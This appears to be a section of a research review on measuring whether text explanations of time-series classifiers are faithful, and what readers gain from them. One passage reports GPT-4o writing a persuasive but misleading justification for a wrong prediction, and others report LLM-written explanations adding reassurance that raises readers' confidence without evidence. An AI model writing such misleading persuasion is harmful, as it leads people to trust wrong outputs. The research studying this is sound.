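| Signal | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after masking | How far the output falls when filler replaces the named points | One more run of the classifier |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Many repeated explanations |
| Agreement | Whether different attribution methods favour the same points | At least two methods |
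| Judge score | How a second language model rates the text | A judge, and evidence for its prompt |
| Stated confidence | How sure the writing model reports being | One more line in the prompt |

### The size of the drop

The flip check ranks a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 above one from 0.94 to 0.51. Ranking them by the size of the drop, 0.03 against 0.43, is more sensible.

However, probabilities are compressed near 1, so a large change in the model's output can look small. If masking lowers the output from 0.999 to 0.98, the drop is only 0.019. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same change is from 6.9 to 3.9, a fall of 3.0. The fall from 0.94 to 0.51 is 2.7 on that scale. The two scales rank these explanations in opposite orders, so anyone setting a threshold has to choose a scale first.

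A graded drop still has the flip check's other weaknesses, including its dependence on the filler.

Baer and colleagues tested whether masking results correlate with correct explanations on their eight artificial data sets, which have patterns hidden in noise. For each series, they measured how well the attribution located the pattern and how much more the class probability fell when they masked the highest-scoring points first rather than the lowest. The average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the data set and class. Even at the top of that range, many series with a strong masking result would have had an attribution that located the pattern poorly.

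The two measures also often favoured different classes. In one data set, the classes were sine waves of two heights. For a convolutional network and an attribution method that masks readings, the location score was 0.308 for the lower wave and 0.681 for the higher one. The masking scores, with zeros as filler, were 0.561 for the lower wave and 0.231 for the higher one. An operator who relied on the masking score would have trusted the explanations for the lower wave more, even though they were less accurate.

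Some of this mismatch may arise because a network can recognise a pattern by its edges, while the answer key covers the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues also masked 30 or 60 of the 150 time steps, far more than a sentence usually mentions. Their result is a reason for caution about masking in general, but it might not hold for a text that mentions a single sharp peak.

### Stability under small changes

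If sensor noise too small to affect the decision changes the explanation completely, the explanation is hard to trust. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turned this idea into the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. Let E(x) be the list of attribution scores for an input x, and let d be the distance between two such lists. The version for input noise is:

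ERI-S = 1 / (1 + average of d(E(x), E(x + noise)))

If noise moves the scores by an average distance of 0.25, ERI-S is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A score of 1 means they don't move at all. Other versions duplicate a channel or compare the network at different stages of its training. The temporal version, ERI-T, compares explanations at neighbouring moments of a sequence with T moments:

ERI-T = 1 / (1 + (1/(T − 1)) Σ d(E(x<sub>t</sub>), E(x<sub>t+1</sub>)))

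ERI-T is based on the idea that explanations should change little while a machine runs steadily. But an alarm usually means that the machine has stopped running steadily. When the temperature peak arrives, a correct attribution should shift to it at once, which lowers ERI-T. Sengupta and colleagues accept that explanations should be expected to change abruptly when the signal's behavior changes, so a low ERI-T around an alarm is poor evidence against the explanation.

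High stability is weak evidence in an explanation's favour, because neither formula depends on what the classifier used. Sengupta and colleagues show this with an artificial explainer that returns the same scores for every input. It had a perfect ERI-T of 1.0, but its top-ranked inputs had no predictive value (R² of −0.0002). A gradient-based method had an ERI-T of only 0.21, but its top-ranked inputs gave an R² of 0.87.

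Random scores also did surprisingly well on ERI-T. On brain recordings, their average change over time was 0.0042, against 0.0236 for Integrated Gradients. The formula gives an ERI-T of 0.996 for random scores and 0.977 for Integrated Gradients. The random scores were unstable only in other respects, such as under input noise. These figures need some caution, because the same table lists an average distance of −0.2885, and distances can't be negative.

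A simpler check for a text explanation would be to add slight noise to the input series 20 times, generate an explanation each time and count how many name step 31. This would also reveal variation from the language model. It would miss errors that recur every time, such as the miscalculated distances in TSXplain's texts.

### Agreement between attribution methods

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can rank the same time step first and both be wrong, because they may share an assumption. Suppose a torque sensor sticks at its long-run average for ten steps, and the classifier has learned to raise an alarm when this happens. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients is a flat line at that average, all ten stuck readings get a score of zero because they equal the baseline. SHAP with the same baseline also gives them zero, because it replaces each stuck reading with an identical value. The methods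 agree, and slight noise hardly changes the result, but a text explanation based on these scores will wrongly attribute the alarm to other readings.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5, so a rule that withheld every disputed explanation would withhold many. Some methods also disagree because they compute different quantities. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change in a value, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing it, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline. But methods that share a baseline also share its mistakes, as with the stuck sensor.

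Another approach compares explanations across several trained models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes reporting an explanation when its agreement score is above 0.7 and flagging uncertainty when it is below 0.5. It describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees and warns that the thresholds may not suit other settings. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is right about the operator's own network. If temperature and torque both peak before every fault, one network may use temperature and another torque. Their explanations would disagree, even though each could be right about its own network.

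### Ratings and statements from language models

A judge model's score depends on the evidence in its prompt. A good judge can use the recording to detect that a text calls a drop a peak, and the attribution to detect a reversed sign, but it can't determine from either whether the attribution is right. In the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues, the judges gave nearly the same accuracy ratings to explanations written with and without attributions. A weak judge also makes errors of its own, as some of the models in *TSQueryBench* did.

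The writing model can also add a confidence figure to its text, such as "confidence: 90 per cent". If it wrote the text from attribution scores, it had no access to the classifier, so the figure can reflect only the prompt and the model's general knowledge. The figure might be high because overheating is a familiar fault. If the prompt includes the classifier's probability of 0.94, the model might repeat that number, and a reader would then mistake confidence in the class for confidence in the stated reason.

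Researchers could test the stated confidence by having the writing model explain the same series twice, once using attributions from the trained network and once using attributions from a copy with random weights. If the stated confidence were equally high both times, it would have no value as a sign of faithfulness. A model that made the prediction itself might have more information on which to base its confidence, but that confidence is also generated text and needs the same test.

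### What GRAIL leaves unexplained

Menadjiev and colleagues take a different approach in GRAIL, which calculates how much of the classifier's output its features fail to reproduce. Even when every feature keeps its real value, GRAIL generates each region again from those features, so the average output v(N) can differ from f(x), the output for the real signal. The difference is called the residual:

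ρ = f(x) − v(N)

If the classifier's log-odds output is 3.0 for a real heartbeat and 2.2 for the generated versions, the residual is 0.8. Either the classifier responds to some detail the features leave out, or the generated heartbeats are unrealistic in a way that changes its output. An explanation that mentions only the named features should then come with a warning.

In the experiments, however, the average size of the residual is 0.000 on every data set because GRAIL adds an extra item to each region that restores all the detail the features miss. This item receives credit as if it were a feature. With every item present, the generated signal is identical to the real one, so the residual must be zero. In the sample sentence for an abnormal heartbeat, 0 per cent of the decision is unexplained, but the extra items would make this true of any heartbeat.

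The share of the credit that goes to named features is more informative. On the engine-sensor data, it was only 18 per cent with the default generator, which draws smooth curves, and about half with a generator that draws rougher ones. The rest went to items that a sentence can't name. Yet the default generator had the higher faithfulness correlation, 0.864 against 0.790.

The sample sentence also gives the score of the strongest feature as 4.16 ± 0.09. The ± 0.09 presumably arises because GRAIL restores the features in a limited number of random orders. Trying more orders would shrink this range further, even if the generator were unrealistic.

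Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether the generator's own uncertainty estimates were well calibrated. If they are, half of the real readings lie below the predicted median, nine tenths below the predicted 90th percentile, and so on. They measured the largest gap between the expected and actual shares, where 0 is perfect. With the regions given in advance, the gap was 0.39 for the synthetic data and 0.23 for heartbeats, with 20 cases in each test. A gap of 0.39 could mean that 89 per cent of readings fell below the predicted median instead of 50 per cent.

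They conclude that the uncertainty is miscalibrated exactly where the attributions are most faithful. GRAIL's attributions did well on both data sets when the test used its own filler. But the calibration results cover only these two data sets, so they can't show whether calibration was better where the attributions were worse. In practice, the generator's spread does not support a confidence interval, and a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the spread is right.

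The log-density that the generator assigns to the real signal, measured in the same test, may be more useful as a warning. Its average fell from −12.4 to −67.0 when GRAIL had to find the regions of a heartbeat itself instead of using cardiologists' marks. In the main experiment, the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.828 to 0.496 with regions that GRAIL had found. The calibration gap rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. These are averages, so they don't show that a low density would pick out the individual heartbeats with bad explanations.

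### Abstention

When evidence is weak, a system can abstain, meaning that it withholds its output and passes the case to a person. ConceptTime, the classifier presented in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, has a score for this purpose. A forecasting network predicts each reading from the earlier ones, and ConceptTime cuts the recording into segments where the real readings were most surprising. It summarises how each segment departed from the forecast and compares that summary with typical summaries, called concepts, learned from training data. A small classifier then chooses the class from weights that show which concepts each segment resembles.

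The weights hide how good the resemblance is. With two concepts and a scaling constant of 1, a segment at distances 1 and 3 gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A segment at distances 11 and 13 gets exactly the same weights, although it resembles neither concept, and the classifier can be just as confident about it. ConceptTime therefore also computes:

F = exp(−(1/(Kτ)) Σ d<sub>j</sub>)

Here K is the number of segments, d<sub>j</sub> is the distance from segment j to its nearest concept, and τ is the median distance in the training data. A recording whose segments all lie at distance τ has an F of 0.37. Because F uses the average distance, the other segments can dilute the effect of one strange segment. If seven segments lie at the median distance and one lies eight times as far away, F is 0.15, the same as if all eight lay nearly twice as far away as usual.

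ConceptTime's "fidelity" score, F, measures how well the learned concepts cover the input, not whether an explanation is faithful. ConceptTime computes one score for the whole recording and withholds the class when that score is too low, but a person can still inspect the concept weights. It has no separate rule for the explanation, so it can't keep a well-supported class and withhold only a doubtful explanation. REX, a system by Stradiotti and colleagues, withholds both the class and the explanation when a second model estimates that the explanation is poor, even if the class is right.

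F was good at detecting artificial damage to phone recordings, with an AUROC of 0.864 for mild noise and 0.992 for strong noise. It was worse at detecting real changes. When bearings ran under new operating conditions, its average AUROC was 0.666, compared with 0.528 for the classifier's confidence. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of the recordings from new conditions would also have flagged 72 per cent of the familiar ones. The classifier's confidence was much better than F at detecting wrong classes in epilepsy recordings. These tests covered unfamiliar inputs and wrong classes, so they don't show whether F is low when an explanation is wrong. The developers warn that a familiar pattern can still be misclassified, and that a concept may reflect a sensor fault.

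### Testing a signal

Testing a confidence signal requires explanations already known to be right or wrong from other evidence, such as a planted pattern. Suppose that 40 of 200 explanations are wrong, and that the signal flags 50, of which 24 are wrong. It then finds 60% of the wrong explanations but also flags 26 correct ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 26 | 50 |
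| Not flagged | 16 | 134 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The flag's precision is 24/50 = 48 per cent, and its recall is 24/40 = 60 per cent. Of the 150 unflagged explanations, 16 are wrong, an error rate of 10.7 per cent, down from 20 per cent for the full set. Flagging 50 at random would catch about 10 wrong explanations and leave the error rate at about 20 per cent, so the signal has some value. But it also flags 26 of the 160 correct explanations, or 16 per cent.

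The recall estimate is based on only 40 wrong explanations, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 45 to 74 per cent. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of 200 explanations were wrong, a signal with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 6 of them and flag about 31 correct ones, a precision of 16 per cent. The threshold should be chosen on a separate set of explanations, and the counts should be split by class because Baer and colleagues found that masking results differed greatly between classes.

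Stradiotti and colleagues used a similar design, but on tables of features rather than time series. They trained REX on labelled explanations and tested it on others. Its AUROC on the sleep data was 0.77, but the test was partly circular because they labelled the least faithful and least stable tenths of the explanations as poor, then gave REX the same faithfulness and stability measurements as inputs. A version trained only to predict simulated judgements of plausibility did almost as well, at 0.76. They also had 149 people rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will score. REX's AUROC there was 0.64, against 0.46 for the model's confidence, but these ratings measure only how plausible people find an explanation.

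The time-series studies do not report such a count. Munir and colleagues report how often their label is "low", but not how many of the explanations with that label are wrong. Sengupta and colleagues use ERI to compare methods, and Baer and colleagues report correlations without a threshold. None of these studies, nor those of GRAIL and ConceptTime, gives the precision or recall of a flag for wrong explanations.

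Such a count would be fairly easy on the Spike data, at least for series that contain a decisive spike. The answer key gives the reading that the text should mention. A program could mask the points the text names, repeat the attribution with noise, and run a second method on the same series. Each signal could then have its own table like the one above.

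## What readers gain from the text

Most studies of readers collect their opinions of an explanation but don't test what it helps them do. Opinions can show whether a text is clear and whether people like it, but not whether it accurately describes how the classifier made its decision.

### Surveys of opinion

Munir and colleagues had seven experts and six novices judge 20 TSXplain texts about the synthetic machine data. Participants said whether each text was relevant, sufficient and correct, and the experts also said whether it was meaningful and satisfactory. Most called the texts relevant and correct. The paper reports that 20 per cent of experts and 22.5 per cent of novices found them insufficient. Twenty per cent of seven people is not a whole number, so these figures are probably shares of all judgements (28 of 140 for the experts and 27 of 120 for the novices).

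No group saw the plots without the text, so the survey can't show what the text added. Participants also couldn't check whether the network had relied on the points mentioned in the text.

Pourghasem surveyed 12 people about the phone recordings. Three counted as experts because they rated their own familiarity with explanation methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each participant saw 12 recordings, two for each activity, and each recording came with a plot of the signal and a plot of the attribution scores. They rated a template text and a Llama text for each recording from 1 to 5.

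Both groups gave the Llama texts higher average ratings for faithfulness, helpfulness, completeness and clarity. The differences were statistically significant on all four measures for non-experts, but only on helpfulness and clarity for experts. The test treated every rating as independent, but the 108 non-expert comparisons came from only nine people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

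Participants preferred the Llama text in about 78 per cent of cases. Experts preferred the template in only 6 per cent of their responses, and non-experts in 11 per cent. Experts chose text and plots together as the most helpful format 81 per cent of the time, and non-experts 68 per cent. All the experts' votes for text alone came from one participant, who had trouble reading some of the plots because of colour blindness.

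### Why readers can't rate faithfulness

Non-experts in the Leiden survey rated the template text as less faithful than the Llama text, even though the template copies its points directly from the attribution scores and so can't name the wrong ones. Participants had been instructed to check whether each text pointed to the right parts of the attribution plot. Pourghasem suggests that the template text's lack of clarity lowered its other ratings too. Some participants may also have marked it down for omissions, since the non-expert template named at most three channels and one person complained that it left out relevant points.

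Even a perfect comparison with the plot would not have measured faithfulness to the classifier. Suppose two factories show their operators the same temperature curve, attribution plot and sentence about a peak at step 31. In one factory, the classifier did respond to the peak, so the sentence is true. In the other, the classifier responded to a dip in torque, so the attribution and the sentence are both wrong. The operators have identical information, so they have no basis for rating the two sentences differently, and asking more operators or more experienced ones would not help.

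In the smart-home surveys, the wording clearly affected the ratings. Participants rated GPT-4o's explanations of the neural network's decisions higher than the fixed-rule text, although both used the same sensor states. Fiori and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o's more convincing wording, which linked the sensor states to what the person might have been doing. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded about a third for failing attention checks.

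Such links can make a wrong prediction sound reasonable. In one case, a person was eating, but the network predicted that they were clearing the table. GPT-4o cited pressure on a dining chair as a sign that the person was sitting while clearing the table. People rarely clear a table sitting down, so this evidence should have counted against the prediction. Participants saw only correct predictions, so none of them rated this explanation.

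People are better placed to judge factual accuracy. For *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), a study of a model that finds and explains anomalies in plots, six volunteers rated explanations while looking at the curve with the true anomaly shaded red, so they could tell whether a text described a drop as a spike. They rated the specially trained model's texts as better supported by the plot than the original model's. A similar study, *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026), warns that its human ratings do not show that the reports are causally valid.

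### Predicting the classifier with written rules

Martí-Pérez and colleagues used forward simulation to test their rules on 20 computer science graduate students and people with similar training. Each participant did one task on Chinatown and one on ECG200, the heartbeat data. For each task, they saw three typical series from each class and predicted the classifier's label for ten new series. Half of the participants had GPT-5.1's written rules only for Chinatown, and the other half had them only for ECG200.

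| Data set | Agreement, examples only | Agreement, with rules | Confidence, examples only | Confidence, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 0.798 | 0.930 | 3.13 | 3.75 |
| ECG200 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 2.68 | 4.13 |
| Both | 0.784 | 0.861 | 2.90 | 3.94 |

Agreement is the share of predictions that matched the classifier, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. (The Chinatown confidence figures follow from the other two rows, since each condition had ten people per data set.)

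The rules helped participants get about 1.3 more series right out of ten on Chinatown, but only about 0.2 more on ECG200. Yet their confidence rose by 1.45 points on ECG200 and only 0.62 on Chinatown. With the rules, participants were more confident on ECG200 than on Chinatown, even though they were wrong about three times as often. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that explaining a time-series classifier's decisions can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

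The improvement in agreement across both data sets was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and 13 of the 20 participants did better with rules than without. But ten participants had rules only for Chinatown and the other ten only for ECG200, so each person's two scores came from different data sets. Most of the average benefit came from Chinatown, where participants scored 0.930 with rules and 0.798 without. On ECG200, they scored 0.793 with rules and 0.770 without.

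Martí-Pérez and colleagues generated three sets of rules for each data set and gave participants the set that had worked best for a language model, so an operator who received the first set generated might benefit less. Participants' accuracy correlated with their familiarity with time-series plots (0.51) much more strongly than with their familiarity with machine learning (0.09).

### Rules that help a language model more than a person

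Before the human study, the researchers had GPT-5.1 make the same kind of predictions on four data sets, using either the examples or the rules. The table also includes human results from an earlier study, *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025), in which people saw only examples.

| Data set | People, examples only | GPT-5.1, examples only | GPT-5.1, rules |
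|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 66% | 70% | 97% |
| UMD | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| ECG200 | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 72% | 58% | 57% |

On UMD, the rules raised GPT-5.1's agreement with the classifier by 54 points, but people could gain at most 4 because they already scored 96 per cent without them. With only examples, GPT-5.1 scored 38 per cent, barely better than guessing among UMD's three classes. The rules evidently made up for its difficulty in comparing plots, which people didn't have. GPT-5.1 also wrote the rules, and Martí-Pérez and colleagues caution that the rules may suit that model better than a human reader.

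On the Chinatown dataset, people working from examples scored 66 per cent in the earlier study and about 80 per cent in the later one. This difference is as large as the benefit of the rules, so comparisons between separate groups of readers need care.

Martí-Pérez and colleagues think the rules for ECG200 failed because their wording was vague. The Chinatown rules give numerical limits, while the ECG200 rules use terms such as "sharp" and "tends to". In interviews, participants said such terms were hard to apply to borderline cases. The researchers still want to keep some vagueness because people naturally describe curves this way. They suggest linking phrases such as "slow recovery" to specific regions of the plot.

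This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The heartbeat classes may simply be harder to separate by eye, in which case precise rules would not help much either. Researchers could test the account directly by giving one group the existing ECG200 rules and another group the same rules with numerical limits. Longer rules may not help, since the number of words had no simple relationship with GPT-5.1's accuracy.

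### Five experiments with language models as readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-written explanations improve judgements about forecasts. They used 60 test weeks of household electricity data from their earlier study of text quality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP scores and stood in for human readers. The models made 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

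| Experiment | What the reader judges | Correct without text | Correct with text | Correct with one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the forecast error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| 2 | The same, with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| 3 | Effect of changing the inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| 4 | Size of the error, after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| 5, normal inputs | Whether the forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
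| 5, altered inputs | Whether the forecast is reliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0% |

The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer in the first four experiments, and for always answering "reliable" in the fifth.

In the first experiment, the reader was given the forecast and had to place its error in one of four bands, from under 5 per cent to at least 30 per cent. Lukassen and colleagues call this forward simulation, although the reader did not have to predict the forecast itself. An explanation of why a model made a forecast may contain little information about the size of its error. Adding the text to the SHAP scores and general error figures lowered accuracy from 0.417 to 0.392, but the change was not significant.

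Even this small drop may come from the format of the answers. The confidence rating was unreadable in 13 of 120 cases without the text and 38 of 240 with it, and all of those answers were counted as wrong. Excluding those answers, accuracy was 46.7 per cent without the text and 46.5 per cent with it.

The readers would also have done better by always choosing the 5 to 15 per cent band, which was right for 29 of the 60 weeks. The same was true in the second and fourth experiments. Since the readers were so poor at judging the size of an error, their failure to improve is only weak evidence that the text contained nothing useful.

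The third experiment is closer to forward simulation. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked readers whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5 per cent of its old value. Accuracy rose from 53.3 per cent without the text to 57.9 per cent with it, but the difference was again not significant. The text also brought readers' confidence closer to their accuracy. Their most confident answers were right 71 per cent of the time with the text and 56 per cent without it. This improvement in calibration was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

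In the fourth experiment, the reader studied five earlier weeks with the correct answers, then judged a new week that came with no explanation. Adding explanations to the five examples raised accuracy from 36.4 to 40.5 per cent, but the uncertainty was large. DeepSeek-R1 improved by 9 points and GPT-4o got slightly worse.

None of the first four experiments found a significant benefit, but they don't rule one out. Lukassen and colleagues decided to treat an effect as practically zero if at least 95 per cent of its estimated probability lay within a narrow band around zero, and no comparison came close to meeting that standard.

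### Did the text inflate confidence?

The first experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* doesn't support the abstract's claim that the explanations inflated readers' self-reported confidence. Confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5 when readers received both the SHAP scores and the error figures, then to 3.92 when the text was added, but the last increase was not significant (p = 0.62). Among wrong answers, confidence rose from 3.46 to 3.83 before the text was added and to 3.90 afterwards.

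The second experiment, which offers better support, repeated the comparison and added a control in which readers received an explanation written for a different week. Confidence averaged 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise was significant with the right text and narrowly missed significance with the wrong one (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence.

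That conclusion goes too far because the control text was not empty. The writing prompt asked for advice on how far to trust the forecast, and the general error figures were the same for every week. One published explanation tells the reader to "reasonably trust the prediction" and allow a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours. Much of this advice would apply equally well to another week, so even the wrong text could contain content that raised confidence. (For the week in question, the forecast was off by almost 33 kilowatt-hours.)

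The rise in average confidence with the right text came entirely from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o's average was 4.00 both without a text and with the right one. DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 3.62 without a text to 3.90 with the right one, but only to 3.71 with the wrong one. The text's content may therefore have affected DeepSeek-R1's confidence quite a lot.

Explanations of other kinds of AI decision can also contain reassurance. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of trust in explanation graphics, a language model described a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Its description included the claim that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study. This claim could increase a reader's trust without giving any evidence about the board. Researchers would have to remove such statements to measure the effect of the reasons alone.

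### Unusual inputs

In the fifth experiment, the text made the reader significantly worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered the past consumption figures for each week, making them abnormally low in the cold season and abnormally high in the warm season, and then produced new forecasts, SHAP scores and explanations. The reader correctly called these forecasts unreliable 30 per cent of the time without the text and 15 per cent of the time with it.

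The text also made readers less likely to call a normal forecast unreliable, reducing these false warnings from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent. In Lukassen and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a warning fell about threefold for both normal and altered inputs. The text therefore seems to have made readers more reluctant to give any warning, without making them much worse at telling the two kinds of input apart. This would still be dangerous where a missed warning does more harm than a false alarm.

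Almost all of the lost warnings came from DeepSeek-R1, which detected 55 per cent of the altered cases without the text and 29 per cent with it. GPT-4o detected only 5 per cent without the text and less than 1 per cent with it. These results do not show how an engineer or a newer language model would respond.

The explanations in this experiment described the SHAP scores for the altered inputs, so the reasons they gave were not made up. But they gave an orderly account of a forecast that nobody should have trusted. Lukassen and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the inputs are unusual and showing any warning before the explanation, though they didn't test this.

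### Reliance on wrong explanations

None of the human studies above deliberately gave people wrong explanations of a time-series classifier's decisions, which is necessary to measure whether people rely on them. The ECG200 results show that people can become more confident without becoming much more accurate, but the rules they saw came from a set chosen for its usefulness. The smart-home examples show that GPT-4o can write a persuasive case for a wrong prediction, but they don't show that people believe it.

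The second electricity experiment came closest to testing whether wrong explanations mislead readers, because it gave them explanations written for other weeks. Their accuracy was 45.8 per cent with these texts and 45.0 per cent without any, so the texts did not measurably mislead them. But the readers were language models that had little skill at the task, and they could check the texts against the correct SHAP scores, which an operator who receives only a sentence can't do.

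*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study design that researchers could adapt to text explanations. Participants looked at a curve with a heat map of important regions and predicted the class an AI would assign. They received feedback during practice but not during the test. Researchers could replace the heat map with a sentence and make some sentences name the wrong sensor or time step. If people followed the wrong sentences as readily as the right ones, that would be direct evidence of overreliance.

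Human studies of other explanation formats are also scarce. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of explanations that show how a series would have to change to get a different prediction, finds that most research has focused on algorithms rather than the people who use them.

### Showing readers a confidence signal

None of these time-series studies tested whether a confidence signal helps readers decide which explanations to trust. TSXplain's expert texts can end with "high" or "low" confidence, but Munir and colleagues don't report whether the survey participants saw these labels. They also didn't compare texts with and without the labels. In the study by Martí-Pérez and colleagues, the participants gave the confidence ratings. The advice in the electricity texts was about the forecast, not the accuracy of the explanation.

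Research on other kinds of AI advice gives reason for doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a study in which people were more likely to accept advice with a high confidence score, but their decisions did not improve. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing when it was unsure didn't help them find the right answer. Another study found that hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept advice, but no more accurate.

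*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which about 200 participants were roughly as confident in their decisions with explanations as without them. The rise in confidence on ECG200 may therefore not apply to every kind of explanation. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI system's certainty was high, averaging about 5.9 out of 7, than when it was low, averaging about 5.6.

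These results mostly concern certainty about an answer. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) is closer to what an operator would need, because it studied uncertainty in the attribution itself. It compared showing people this uncertainty with suppressing it, and measured trust, perceived helpfulness and the quality of decisions. A similar trial with TSXplain could give one group the real "high" and "low" labels, another group randomly assigned labels and a third group none. The real labels would be useful if they led people to reject more of the wrong explanations without rejecting more of the right ones.
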